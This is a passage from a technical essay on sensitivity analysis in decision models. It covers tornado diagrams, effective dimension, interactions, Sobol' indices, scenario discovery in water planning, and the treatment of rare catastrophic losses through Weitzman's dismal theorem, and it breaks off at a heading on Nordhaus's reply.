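An input can reverse the choice on its own only if its hᵢ is larger than the average advantage, a. If k inputs can do this, the squares of their hᵢ add up to more than k × a². That sum can't exceed σ², so k must be less than (σ/a)².

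For the county's water plants, σ² is 16² + 8² + 4² = 336 and a² is 100, so at most three inputs could be decisive. Only construction cost is decisive in this case. If the preferred option leads by at least one standard deviation, no input can be decisive alone.

The limit on how many inputs can each change the choice rises quickly as the options get closer in value. If plant A led by $1 million instead of $10 million, construction cost, resale value and upkeep could each change the choice.

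### Dividing one input into sixteen

Construction cost is a single input because the analyst wrote it as one. Suppose a colleague replaces it with 16 independent parts, such as concrete, pumps and labor, each equally likely to add or subtract $4 million. The variance is unchanged, because 16 × 4² = 16² = 256.

| | One construction cost | Sixteen parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from construction | 256 | 256 |
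| Share of squared swing in the advantage, per input | 76% | 4.8% |
| Advantage when one such input is high | –$6 million | $6 million |
| Information value of each input alone | $3 million | $0 |
| Information value of all construction inputs together | $3 million | $2.6 million |

One decisive input has become 16 inputs that individually have no information value, although the uncertainty about the plant is as large as before. Learning all 16 would still change the choice whenever ten or more were high. The probability of this is 23 percent and the average gain when it happens is $11.5 million, which gives the $2.6 million in the table.

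An analyst can also shorten a list by merging inputs. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether one inquiry could resolve them all. Construction cost is a sensible single input if a contractor will quote a fixed price for the whole plant, because that quote settles the cost of all 16 parts. If 16 unrelated suppliers set the prices, someone would have to ask each of them, even though the model has only one input for construction cost.

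A financial example shows how much the count can depend on the division. Case (2025), in *Confidence intervals for empirical convergence rates of randomised quasi-Monte Carlo*, studied contracts whose payout depends on a share price at 121 dates during a year. The simulation needs 121 random inputs, and there are several ways to turn them into a price path:

- In the step-by-step method, each input sets the random part of the price change from one date to the next.
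- In the *Brownian bridge*, the first input determines the final price, the next the price near the middle of the year, and later ones fill in finer detail.
- In the *principal components* method, each input is a pattern of movement across all the dates. The first pushes every price in the same direction.

All three produce the same distribution of price paths. The table shows how many inputs, taken in order, Case needed to account for 99 percent of the variance in the payout. The average-price contract pays according to the average price over all the dates. The barrier contract does too, but it pays nothing if the price, which starts at 100, is 130 or higher on any date.

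| Method | Average-price contract, 121 dates | Average-price contract, 256 dates | Barrier contract, 121 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 99 | 208 | 121 |
| Brownian bridge | 7 | 7 | 118 |
| Principal components | 2 | 2 | 119 |

For the average-price contract, "two inputs matter" and "99 inputs matter" are both correct descriptions of the same uncertainty. Doubling the number of dates doubles the step-by-step count but does not change the other two counts. The two inputs on the shorter list, however, are principal components, each a mix of all 121 price changes, so nobody could look one up or ask an expert about it.

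None of the three methods shortens the list for the barrier contract, where a high price on a single date can eliminate the payout. Redescribing the inputs works when the result depends on the general course of events, but may fail when the result depends on many separate conditions.

### One hundred small inputs

Some decisions have no dominant input under any natural description. Suppose the county must also choose between a northern and a southern route for a pipeline. Both routes would carry the same water to the same customers, so demand does not affect the choice. The routes differ in 100 independent items, such as road crossings and land purchases. The northern route's advantage averages $10 million, and each item is equally likely to raise or lower it by $2 million.

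A tornado diagram for the advantage would have 100 bars, each running from $8 million to $12 million. No bar comes near zero, so every input has an information value of exactly zero. An analyst who screened the inputs one at a time would conclude that nothing could change the choice.

To find the actual risk, we add up the variances and treat the total as normally distributed, which is accurate for a sum of 100 independent items:

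1. The variance of the advantage is 100 × 2² = 400, so its standard deviation is $20 million.
2. Zero is 10/20 = 0.5 standard deviations below the average.
3. A normal variable falls that far below its average with a probability of 0.309, so the northern route is the worse one about 31 percent of the time.
4. The EVPI is the average loss avoided by switching in those cases. For a normal distribution it equals the standard deviation times the height of the standard normal curve at 0.5, minus the average advantage times the probability in step 3: 20 × 0.352 – 10 × 0.309 = 7.04 – 3.09, or about $4 million.

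The choice between the water plants has an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of $3.75 million, and plant A is the worse plant 37.5 percent of the time. The two decisions are therefore about equally risky, but in one of them learning a single input is worth $3 million, while in the other learning any one input alone is worth nothing.

Testing small groups of inputs wouldn't help much. Even if five items all turned out badly, the expected advantage would fall only to zero, so learning any five has no value. Learning 25 would be worth about $0.8 million, and learning 50 about $2 million. The screening fails even though the inputs don't interact and their effects just add.

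The zeros depend on the items being independent. Suppose every pair had a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the same ground conditions affect them all. The standard deviation of the advantage would rise from $20 million to $66 million. Each item would also provide information about the other 99, so one bad result would lower the expected advantage by 2 + 99 × 0.1 × 2 = $21.8 million, to –$11.8 million. Learning any single item would then be worth $5.9 million. The tornado diagram would not change, because it varies each item with the other 99 held at base.

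### Two meanings of effective dimension

Researchers who compute averages over many uncertain inputs have a name for the number that really matter: the model's *effective dimension*. The idea came from a surprise in finance. Methods that should have struggled with hundreds of inputs worked very well on some securities with 360. To explain this, Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen (1997), in *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, studied similar securities and defined effective dimension in two ways, which Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, restates:

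- In the *truncation sense*, it is the smallest number r such that the first r inputs, including any interactions among them, account for 99 percent of the variance.
- In the *superposition sense*, it is the smallest r such that effects involving at most r inputs at a time account for 99 percent of the variance.

The pipeline decision has an effective dimension of 99 in the truncation sense, because every item contributes 1 percent. In the superposition sense its effective dimension is 1, because the items don't interact. A model can therefore have the lowest possible dimension in the superposition sense even when no input is important.

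For one of the mortgage securities, Caflisch and colleagues estimated that the separate effects of the 360 inputs accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance. That makes the security's value easy to compute, but the figure would be the same whether three inputs mattered or all 360 did. *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) leaves a similar ambiguity. It starts from the premise that many functions met in practice depend mainly on a few inputs, or on interactions among small groups of inputs, and only the first of these supports a short list of important inputs.

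### What happens as models grow

In *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) examined how both kinds of dimension change as modelers add detail. They replaced the truncation measure with a simpler count of the inputs that each account for more than 5 percent of the variance, including all their interactions. The pipeline decision has no influential inputs by that count.

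Researchers generated more than two million artificial models by combining 13 kinds of curve and switching on interactions at random. Uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, tended to rise with the number of inputs and the size of the groups that interacted. Adding interactions increased uncertainty even with the number of inputs fixed at 15, whereas adding inputs alone did not always increase it.

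Puy and colleagues then applied their measures to working models. One simulates radioactive material leaking from a waste store and has ten uncertain inputs.

| Stage of the model | Influential inputs up to that stage |
|---|---|
| Waste | 1 |
| Buffer around the waste | 2 |
| Surrounding rock | 5 |
| Environment, including people | 6 |

Uncertainty grew at every stage, most of all between the buffer and the rock. Puy and colleagues conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose that reaches people. The number of influential inputs depends on the choice of value measure, since two are influential for one standard and six for the other.

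Puy and colleagues also state that about 20 percent of a model's inputs usually produce about 80 percent of the effects. They cite earlier work for this and don't test it, and six influential inputs out of ten is well above 20 percent. Their three epidemic models are mixed evidence that detail adds uncertainty. The most detailed model was the most uncertain, but the middle one was almost exactly as uncertain as the simplest, despite its higher effective dimension.

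*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) uses geometry to reach a similar conclusion. If each input is equally likely to be low, central or high, every added input creates more scenarios far from the central one, and the paper infers that uncertainty grows. With ten such inputs, the chance that all take their central values is 1 in 59,049, which is a good reason not to treat a base case as a forecast. But inferring that uncertainty grows requires a further assumption. Splitting the construction cost added 15 inputs to the county's model without changing its variance. *Mind the hubris* (2022) uses the same geometry more cautiously, arguing that added inputs tend to increase uncertainty if they introduce active interactions.

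### When a short list is enough

An analyst can check whether the inputs left off a list matter as a group. Let r be the standard deviation of their combined effect on one option's advantage over another. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, r is the square root of the sum of their squared 10–90 swings, divided by 2.56. When there are only two options and the effects add, learning the values of all the omitted inputs can't be worth more than r/2 on average, whatever the decision-maker knows about the others. This is because the average size of a deviation from the mean is at most r, and only deviations in one direction, which account for half of that average, favor switching options.

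If the county's analyst omits upkeep, r is $4 million and the limit is $2 million. The true figure is $250,000 for a county that knows the other inputs, so the limit is loose, but calculating it takes only one line of arithmetic. If the analyst keeps any three of the 100 pipeline items and omits the rest, r is $19.7 million and the limit is $9.8 million, which is nearly the whole average advantage and a clear sign that three items aren't enough.

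A short list is most likely to pass this test when the first few inputs swing the advantage much more than the rest, or when the analyst has grouped inputs that share a cause. It also helps if the preferred option's lead is large compared with the combined uncertainty, not just with each input's swing. A short list is least likely to pass when the two options are similar and each is built from dozens of comparable items. The large uncertainties they share cancel, so the choice depends on many small differences that no short list can represent.

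## Inputs that matter only in combination

A tornado diagram misses the 100 pipeline items because each one is small. It can also miss an input with a large effect if that effect depends on another input.

Suppose the county is considering whether to link its water controls to a neighboring county's. The supplier in each county will soon adopt one of two technical standards, with even odds and independently of the other. If both adopt the same standard, the link will be worth $25 million more than separate controls. If they adopt different standards, it will be worth $15 million less. Let x be +1 if the first supplier adopts standard A and –1 if it adopts standard B, and let y describe the second supplier's choice in the same way. In millions of dollars:

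advantage of linking = 5 + 20xy

The average advantage is $5 million, so the county should link. Each input's base value is its average, 0. When y is 0, the product xy is 0 for any x, so the bar for x has no length. The same is true of the bar for y.

The value of learning either choice alone is also zero. If the county learns only the first supplier's choice, the second is still as likely to differ as to match, and linking is still worth $5 million on average. If the county learns both choices, half the time it discovers a mismatch, keeps separate controls and avoids losing $15 million. Learning both is therefore worth 0.5 × 15 = $7.5 million, twice the EVPI of the choice between the water plants.

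The bars are missing because the base value for each supplier's standard is 0, which no supplier can adopt. If the analyst had assumed standard A for both suppliers, each bar would run from –$15 million to $25 million, and the two inputs would look decisive instead of irrelevant. Their information values don't depend on the base case, so learning either input alone would still be worth nothing.

### Pairs that matter although the effects add

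Learning two inputs together can be valuable even when learning either one alone is worth nothing and neither changes the other's effect. For the water plants, neither high upkeep for A nor a high resale value for B changes the choice alone, but together they make B better by $2 million. The chance of both is one quarter, so learning both inputs is worth 0.25 × $2 million = $0.5 million. The two effects simply add, and the information has value only because their sum can be large enough to make B the better plant.

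Felli and Hazen calculated the information value of every pair of the ten uncertain inputs in the throat-cancer decision. The most valuable pair was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation and the quality of life after radiation, worth 3.29 percent of the 108 weeks expected from the best treatment, or about 25 days. The second was the same survival chance and the chance of dying from surgery, at 2.95 percent. Felli and Hazen were unsure whether gains of this size were significant.

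Both pairs include the input that was worth most alone, so a search that started with single inputs would probably have found them. But the best pair provides less than 60 percent of the value of learning all ten inputs. Getting the rest requires learning larger groups of inputs, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. A model with 60 inputs has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three.

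### How little of the range one-at-a-time runs cover

Saltelli and Annoni gave a geometric argument against one-at-a-time analysis in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Picture two uncertain inputs as the sides of a square, with the base case at its center. The analyst tests the center and the midpoint of each side. These five points all lie within the circle that just touches the four sides, and the circle covers 79 percent of the square. With three inputs, the square becomes a cube and the circle becomes a ball. For an even number of inputs n, the ball's share of the cube is

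π^(n/2) / (2ⁿ × (n/2)!)

| Uncertain inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% |

Even these shares overstate how much of the space is tested, because the tested points lie only on the lines through the center of the ball.

A one-at-a-time analysis never tests combinations in which several inputs are far from their base values. With ten inputs, if their ranges are scaled to the same length, almost every combination is farther from the base case than any the analyst has tested. This doesn't depend on all combinations being equally likely. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and the analyst varies each from its 10th to its 90th percentile, there is only about a 0.16 percent chance that the true combination is no farther from the base case than the farthest one tested.

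But the argument doesn't prove that any particular model behaves unexpectedly in the corners. Nine runs are enough to predict plant A's value in all sixteen combinations of the county's inputs, because the inputs' effects add. The mortgage security that Caflisch and colleagues studied has 360 inputs, so the ball fills almost none of its cube, yet the inputs barely interact. Saltelli wrote in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) that leaving 99.75 percent of the combinations untested amounts to "total blindness". That overstates the problem for an analyst who wrote the model's equations and can see which inputs multiply each other.

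An analyst also can't solve the problem by trying to cover every region of the cube. Splitting each of ten ranges in half gives 1,024 combinations of halves, and 1,000 random runs would miss more than a third of them. Random runs are useful because they give good estimates of averages and variances, including the variance that comes from interactions, without visiting every region.

#### When multiplying inputs causes trouble

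Business models often multiply uncertain inputs, as in Hubbard's lease example, where the machine's savings per unit are multiplied by the number of units. Let c and k be the standard deviations of two independent inputs, each divided by that input's average. The share of the product's variance that comes from their interaction is

c²k² / (c² + k² + c²k²)

In the lease, c is about 0.24 for the number of units and k is about 0.19 for the total savings per unit, so the interaction accounts for only 2 percent of the variance. If c and k were both 1, it would account for a third. In the choice about water controls, the averages of x and y are zero and the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

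A tornado diagram can therefore be nearly right for a model full of multiplication. It is most misleading when one input can reverse the direction of another's effect. More units increase the savings from the lease unless the savings per unit are negative, which is very unlikely. But the first supplier's choice of standard A helps or hurts the county depending entirely on what the second supplier does.

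### How many published analyses vary one input at a time

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed highly cited papers from 19 fields to find out how common the practice is. Their database search found about 6,000 English-language journal articles from 2012 to 2017 whose titles, abstracts or keywords mentioned sensitivity analysis, uncertainty and models. They selected the 20 most cited in each field, read 324 papers and kept 280, discarding those that had no relevant analysis or varied only one input.

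Saltelli and colleagues counted an analysis as global if it moved inputs together, or if it repeated one-at-a-time steps from many starting points. In the version of their paper published in 2019, they concluded that 42 percent of the highly cited papers failed the elementary requirement of properly exploring the input space.

The 42 percent figure is less precise than it looks. It matches the total of the preprint's counts by field, where 215 of 512 classified entries are one-at-a-time analyses and a paper in three fields is counted three times. Elsewhere in the preprint, Saltelli and colleagues put the shares at 34 percent one-at-a-time, 41 percent global, and 25 percent with an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. They also counted papers that varied one input at a time in a clearly nonlinear model, whether for a sensitivity analysis or a simpler estimate of the output's uncertainty.

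| Papers counted as flawed | Share |
|---|---|
| One-at-a-time analysis of a clearly nonlinear model, out of all 280 papers | 20% |
| The same papers, out of the 155 whose method and model were both clear | 37% |
| The same papers plus all the unclear ones, out of all 280 | 65% |

Even the lowest figure is a poor estimate of how many papers reached wrong conclusions. A nonlinear model can have curved effects without interactions, and in that case varying one input at a time across its range can work well. Saltelli and colleagues also didn't rerun the models to check whether a global analysis would have ranked the inputs differently. Their review is good evidence that respected papers often don't test combinations of inputs, but it doesn't show that those combinations would have mattered.

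UABDivulga had earlier put the share of deficient analyses much higher, at 96 percent, based on a study that searched papers for the names of global methods. The 2017 review attributes much of the difference to the keyword search, which could miss simple global methods such as scatterplots and count papers that had no sensitivity analysis at all.

In medicine, the reviewers often found a tornado diagram alongside a simulation that varied all the inputs together. The researchers in those cases already had the runs they needed for a global analysis. They could have plotted the results against each input or used Strong and Oakley's sorting method to estimate information values.

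### First-order and total Sobol' indices

A first-order Sobol' index counts only what an input contributes to the variance by itself. A second version, the *total index*, includes the input's interactions. It measures how much of the variance would remain, on average, if every other input became known. For an input x and a model result V:

first-order index of x = variance of E( V | x ) / variance of V

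total index of x = average of variance( V | all inputs except x ) / variance of V

In the choice about water controls, the advantage is equally likely to be $25 million or –$15 million, so its variance is 20² = 400. The average advantage is $5 million whichever value x takes, so the variance of that average is zero, and so is the first-order index of x. But if the county knows y and not x, the advantage can still be either $25 million or –$15 million. The remaining variance is 400, so the total index of x is 400/400, or 100 percent.

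| Measure | x alone | y alone | x and y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing from a base of 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| First-order index | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Total index | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Information value | $0 | $0 | $7.5 million |

The total indices add up to 200 percent because each input's index includes their whole interaction. If the inputs are independent, a gap between an input's first-order and total indices means that it interacts with another input. An analyst can fix an input whose total index is near zero without losing much of the variance, but a zero bar or a zero first-order index doesn't guarantee this.

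*From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) explains that analysts can estimate total indices while still changing one input at a time. The analyst picks a random starting combination, changes one input, records the difference, and returns to the start before changing the next. The analyst then repeats this from many other random starting points. Suppose the county's analyst starts at x = 1 and y = 1 and redraws x at random. Half the time x stays the same, and half the time the advantage falls by $40 million. The average squared change is 0.5 × 40² = 800, and half of that, 400, is the part of the variance that involves x.

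With 19 inputs, as in the Diagnostics model, each starting point takes 20 runs, so 500 starting points take 10,000 runs, compared with 39 for the team's tornado diagram. A spreadsheet can do 10,000 runs quickly, but a climate or epidemic model may not be able to.

A large total index, like a large first-order index, doesn't show that an input can change the choice. If the average advantage of linking were $25 million instead of $5 million, both total indices would still be 100 percent, but the advantage would never fall below $5 million, so the county would link in every case.

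### Correlation and interaction

Inputs described as "linked" may be correlated, or they may interact. Two inputs are correlated if, in their joint probability distribution, high values of one tend to accompany high or low values of the other. They interact if, in the model, changing one alters the effect of the other.

The difference affects how much learning a single input is worth. If plant A's upkeep and plant B's resale value always rose and fell together, learning that upkeep was high would reveal that the resale value was high too, and the county would switch to B. In the choice about water controls, if the two suppliers had a 75 percent chance of choosing the same standard, the average advantage of linking would rise to $15 million. But learning the first supplier's choice would still be worthless, because the chance of a match would be 75 percent whichever standard it had chosen.

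| Inputs | Correlated? | Interact? | Value of learning one | Value of learning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep and resale value, independent | No | No | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Upkeep and resale value, always moving together | Yes | No | $1 million | $1 million |
| x and y, independent | No | Yes | $0 | $7.5 million |
| x and y, 75 percent likely to match | Yes | Yes | $0 | $3.75 million |

McNamee and Celona's joint sensitivity, which moves a group of inputs together, suits strongly correlated inputs but fails for x and y. When both are low or both are high, the suppliers match and the advantage is $25 million. The county loses money only when the suppliers don't match, and moving x and y together leaves out those cases.

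### Describing failures by a few joint conditions

A model with strong interactions can still have a short summary. The county could summarize its choice about water controls as "link the systems unless the suppliers adopt different standards", which gives a combination of inputs instead of a ranking. For larger models, analysts can look for such combinations with *scenario discovery*, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in a 2010 article, "Thinking inside the box". In *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009), Bryant describes the method's purpose as finding the conditions that could make a policy fail, so that planners can protect against them.

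The analyst works in four steps:

1. Choose a plan and a standard that it has to meet, such as a limit on water shortages.
2. Generate hundreds or thousands of combinations of input values, which analysts call *futures*, and run the model for each.
3. Mark the futures in which the plan fails.
4. Search for a *box*, a set of limits on a few inputs that encloses many failures and few successes.

The most common search is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from one side, choosing the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures among the remaining futures.

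Analysts score a box by its *coverage*, the share of all failures it contains, and its *density*, the share of the futures inside it that are failures. They also prefer boxes that restrict few inputs, because those are easier to explain. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* includes an example modeled on Bryant and Lempert's work, with 882 futures, 89 of which are cases of interest. The first box encloses 45 futures, all of them among the 89, so its density is 100 percent and its coverage is 45/89, or 51 percent. But it restricts six inputs, so even half of the cases of interest need a fairly complicated description.

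#### Water planning in Southern California

RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a larger application, which the research organization completed in early 2020. The district supplies agencies that serve about 19 million people. RAND tested its 2015 plan against five groups of uncertain inputs:

- four projections of housing growth and water use
- 101 combinations of temperature and rainfall trends in the regions that supply the water
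- three assumptions about how groundwater responds to rainfall
- two sets of rules for pumping water from the delta near San Francisco
- whether California completes WaterFix, a project to divert water around the delta

Multiplying these gives 4 × 101 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4,848 futures. The plan failed if the annual chance of a shortage above 10,000 acre-feet was more than 10 percent before 2035. RAND first examined the 2,424 futures in which WaterFix goes ahead. The plan failed in 565 of them, or 23 percent, and the search found three sets of conditions.

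| Growth in housing and water use | Climate conditions by 2050 | Density |
|---|---|---|
| High | Any | 58% |
| Moderate | Local rainfall down by more than 1.7%, local temperature up by more than about 2.5°F, and no large increase in rainfall in any of the three regions that supply imported water | 65% |
| Low | Local rainfall down by more than 22%, and rainfall in the Northern California source region down by more than 11.9% | – |

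The first set of conditions involves a single input. High growth is one of four projections, so it applies to 606 of the 2,424 futures. The plan fails in 58 percent of them, or about 350, which is about 62 percent of all failures. RAND reports that the second set covers more than half of the rest, so the two sets together cover at least 80 percent of the failures. Interactions still matter, because even with high growth the plan succeeds if rainfall increases in all the regions that supply the water.

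This is good evidence that an analysis of thousands of combinations can be summarized briefly. However, the three sets apply only if WaterFix goes ahead, and the plan fails under a wider range of conditions without it. The state has since withdrawn the permit application, so an official who remembered only the three sets would have forgotten an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

The sets also describe where one plan fails, which may not be where another plan would be better. High growth might leave every affordable plan short of water, and growth would then be like demand in the county's choice of plant. To compare two plans, the analyst could mark the futures in which the second plan has the higher value and search for a box around those.

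A density of 58 percent is a share of the futures that RAND generated, not a probability, because some of those futures may be much more likely than others. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* warns that assuming independent inputs when generating futures can affect which inputs seem most important and which policies seem most robust. The search allows for interactions in the model, but if two inputs are correlated in reality, the analyst has to include that correlation when generating the futures.

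#### What the search can miss

PRIM improves its box one cut at a time, which creates a problem similar to the tornado diagram's. In the choice about water controls, linking fails in half of all futures. If the search cuts away the futures in which x is –1, linking still fails in half of the remainder, and the other three possible first cuts give the same result. No first cut improves the box, though a second would isolate a mismatch perfectly. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016) identifies such plateaus as a weakness of PRIM's step-by-step search.

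PRIM can also pick out patterns that appear only by chance in the futures the analyst generated. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) suggests running the search separately on every subset of the important inputs, merging the results, and rejecting any box with a condition that could easily be due to chance. This makes the search more reliable, but the number of subsets doubles with each added input.

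#### Whether people can use the result

In an earlier project, RAND researchers studied a water plan for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, also in Southern California. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) reports that the plan cost more than $3.75 billion in 120 of 200 runs, and that three factors explained 70 percent of those runs.

*Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents workshops where the researchers presented their results to agency staff, local officials and residents. According to Lempert, participants agreed strongly that scenario discovery gave results they could use in planning, but disagreed strongly that it was easy to explain to decision-makers. They agreed somewhat with both statements about traditional scenarios, which the researchers had built by judging which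 driving forces mattered most. Workshops at one agency can't establish how other audiences would respond, but these suggest that a summary with only three factors can still be hard to explain.

The US government has since chosen a simpler form of the method for the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains how the agency tested options for running the river's reservoirs after 2026. It ran each option through 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels. PRIM can restrict several inputs at once, but the agency applied it to one of 15 flow statistics at a time to make the results easier to interpret.

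One result is that under an option called Supply Driven, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during the driest ten-year period. The driest decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Officials can use this threshold without agreeing on the probability of another such drought.

The rule is short partly because it combines ten years of flow into one average. All 15 statistics describe flow, so none of the rules can include the reservoirs' starting level, even if a milder drought would cause a failure when the reservoirs start low. The agency set each threshold so that the option still fails in about one in ten of the futures classed as safe.

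## Rare events and extreme losses

Even methods that vary all the inputs together can miss a danger outside the ranges the analyst sets, and a rare disaster usually lies outside a 10th–90th percentile range.

Suppose plant A has a 2 percent chance of contaminating the county's water at some point, which would cost $600 million. Plant B carries no such risk. The 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of the contamination cost are all zero, so the low, base and high runs are identical and the bar has no length. A is still $10 million ahead in the base case. But the expected loss is 0.02 × $600 million = $12 million, which lowers A's average value to $38 million, $2 million less than B's, so the county should build B.

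A range from the 1st to the 99th percentile would give contamination a bar $600 million long, but it would miss an event with a 0.5 percent chance. It is better to run the model once with contamination and once without, as with technical success in the Diagnostics model. The resulting bar doesn't show how likely contamination is, so the analyst also has to compare its probability with the break-even value of 10/600, or about 1.7 percent, at which A and B are worth the same.

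Value-of-information analysis easily detects the contamination risk once the model includes it. If the county learned that no contamination would occur, it would switch back to A and gain $10 million. There is a 98 percent chance that it would learn this, so the information is worth 0.98 × $10 million = $9.8 million.

| What the county learns | Information value without the contamination risk | Information value with it |
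|---|---|---|
| Whether contamination will occur | – | $9.8 million |
| A's construction cost | $3 million | $7 million |
| B's resale value | $0 | $3 million |
| A's upkeep | $0 | $1 million |
| Demand for water | $0 | $0 |
| All of them | $3.75 million | $13.5 million |

The other inputs become more valuable too, because the plants are now only $2 million apart. Contamination would also have a high Sobol' index, because it accounts for 95 percent of the variance of the advantage. So the failure comes from the 10–90 convention, or from leaving the event out of the model, and doesn't affect every kind of sensitivity analysis.

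In 1,000 random simulation runs, the analyst would expect about 20 contaminations, but the actual number varies enough that A would look like the better plant almost one time in four. The analyst can avoid this problem here by simulating the cases with and without contamination separately and weighting their results by 2 and 98 percent.

### When nobody knows the chance

The 2 percent figure might be little more than a guess. Suppose the county's experts think the chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. The average is still 2 percent, so a county that chooses by expected value still builds B. But the chance is now an uncertain input. If it is 1 percent, A is better by $4 million, so learning the true chance is worth 0.5 × 4 = $2 million.

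The chance of contamination is slow to learn from experience. Suppose 50 similar plants have operated for their full lives without a contamination. The probability of that record is 61 percent if the chance is 1 percent and 22 percent if it is 3 percent. Given that record, the experts should put the average chance at about 1.5 percent. This is enough to reverse the choice, making A better by $0.8 million, but not enough to settle it.

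### Losses with heavy tails

The size of the loss may be as hard to pin down as its chance. Some kinds of loss have a *heavy tail*, which means that the probability of a very large loss falls slowly as the loss grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible contamination costs $200 million, the probability that one costs more than x million dollars is

(200 / x)ᵏ

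where k is the *tail index*. A lower index means a heavier tail. The average cost is 200k/(k – 1) if k is greater than 1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite.

| Tail index | Median cost of a contamination | Average cost | A's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $252 million | $300 million | $4 million |
| 2 | $283 million | $400 million | $2 million |
| 1.5 | $317 million | $600 million | –$2 million |
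| 1.2 | $356 million | $1,200 million | –$14 million |
| 1 | $400 million | Infinite | None |

The median hardly changes from row to row, while the average rises without limit. An analyst who used the typical cost of a contamination would recommend A in every row.

The average is also hard to estimate from past losses. With a tail index of 1.5, only one contamination in a thousand costs more than $20 billion, but these account for a tenth of the average. Most collections of past cases would include none of them, so an estimate based on those cases would be too low.

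### Aversion to risk

So far, the county has chosen by expected value, but a loss of $600 million might be more than it could bear. McNamee and Celona's approximation for the certain equivalent works for moderate risks but fails for rare, severe ones, because a small chance of ruin can have the same variance as a wide spread of ordinary results.

The exact calculation for a decision-maker with a constant risk tolerance R gives the largest sum worth paying to remove the contamination risk:

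R × ln(0.98 + 0.02 × e^(600/R))

| County's risk tolerance | Approximation from variance | Exact sum |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $15.5 million | $16.3 million |
| $300 million | $23.8 million | $36.1 million |
| $100 million | $47 million | $220 million |

All three counties face the same expected loss of $12 million. With a risk tolerance of $300 million, the county should prefer B even if the chance of contamination is only about 0.5 percent, less than a third of the earlier break-even chance.

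### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A poorly known probability, a heavy tail and an aversion to risk can each change a decision. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that together they can make the expected cost of a catastrophe unlimited, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

Suppose future economic growth follows a normal distribution with a known average but an unknown standard deviation, which measures how widely outcomes spread. An economist has to estimate that standard deviation from a limited number of observations, and allowing for errors in the estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely.

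Uncertainty about the standard deviation can make extreme losses much more likely, even when the overall variance stays the same. If the standard deviation is 1, the chance of a result more than 5 below average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.32, the chance rises to about 1 in 25,000.

In Weitzman's model, the distribution of future growth has a heavy tail. Society is averse to risk, so an extra dollar is worth more when people are poorer. As growth becomes more negative, the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially, while the probability of such growth falls much more slowly. The expected value of an extra future dollar is therefore infinite, and society would give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

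Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He put a floor under consumption, at the level where civilization ends, and found that the answer then depended heavily on the floor. He tied it to the amount society would pay to reduce the risk of its own end. If society would give up 1 percent of its consumption to remove a 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe, his formula puts the floor at 1/1,001 of today's consumption. The welfare score for consuming a fraction c of today's amount is then

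1,001 – 1/c

Today's score is 1,000. A 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that reduces the score to zero lowers the expected score to 995. Giving up five sixths (83 percent) of consumption also lowers the score to 995 (1,001 – 6), so society should be willing to pay that much to avoid the risk.

That is Weitzman's own example. If society would pay only a tenth as much for the same reduction in risk, which matches his rough figure for how people value their own lives, the floor is 1/101 and the answer falls to 33 percent. A society indifferent to risk would pay about 0.5 percent. The chance of catastrophe is the same in all three cases, so knowing only that chance is little help in judging how much it should affect the decision.

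Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and found about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C. After allowing for greenhouse gases that warming might release from thawing soils, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and argued that their crudeness was a reason to take the possibility of extreme warming more seriously.

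Weitzman criticized how sensitivity analysis was done in most economic models of climate change. They treated central forecasts of damage as certain and then varied some of the inputs, which might not reach the outcomes that matter most. Random simulation could miss those outcomes too. He recommended deliberately running many more of the worst scenarios, including ones that destroy 99 percent of consumption.

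The analyst has to guess how much damage extreme warming would do. Weitzman compared two damage formulas that are nearly identical at low temperatures. If both are set to a 2.5 percent loss of consumption at 2.5°C, they give losses of 9.3 and 9.6 percent at 5°C. At 20°C the losses are 62 and 80 percent, and we cannot learn from experience which is closer to the truth.

### Nordhaus's reply

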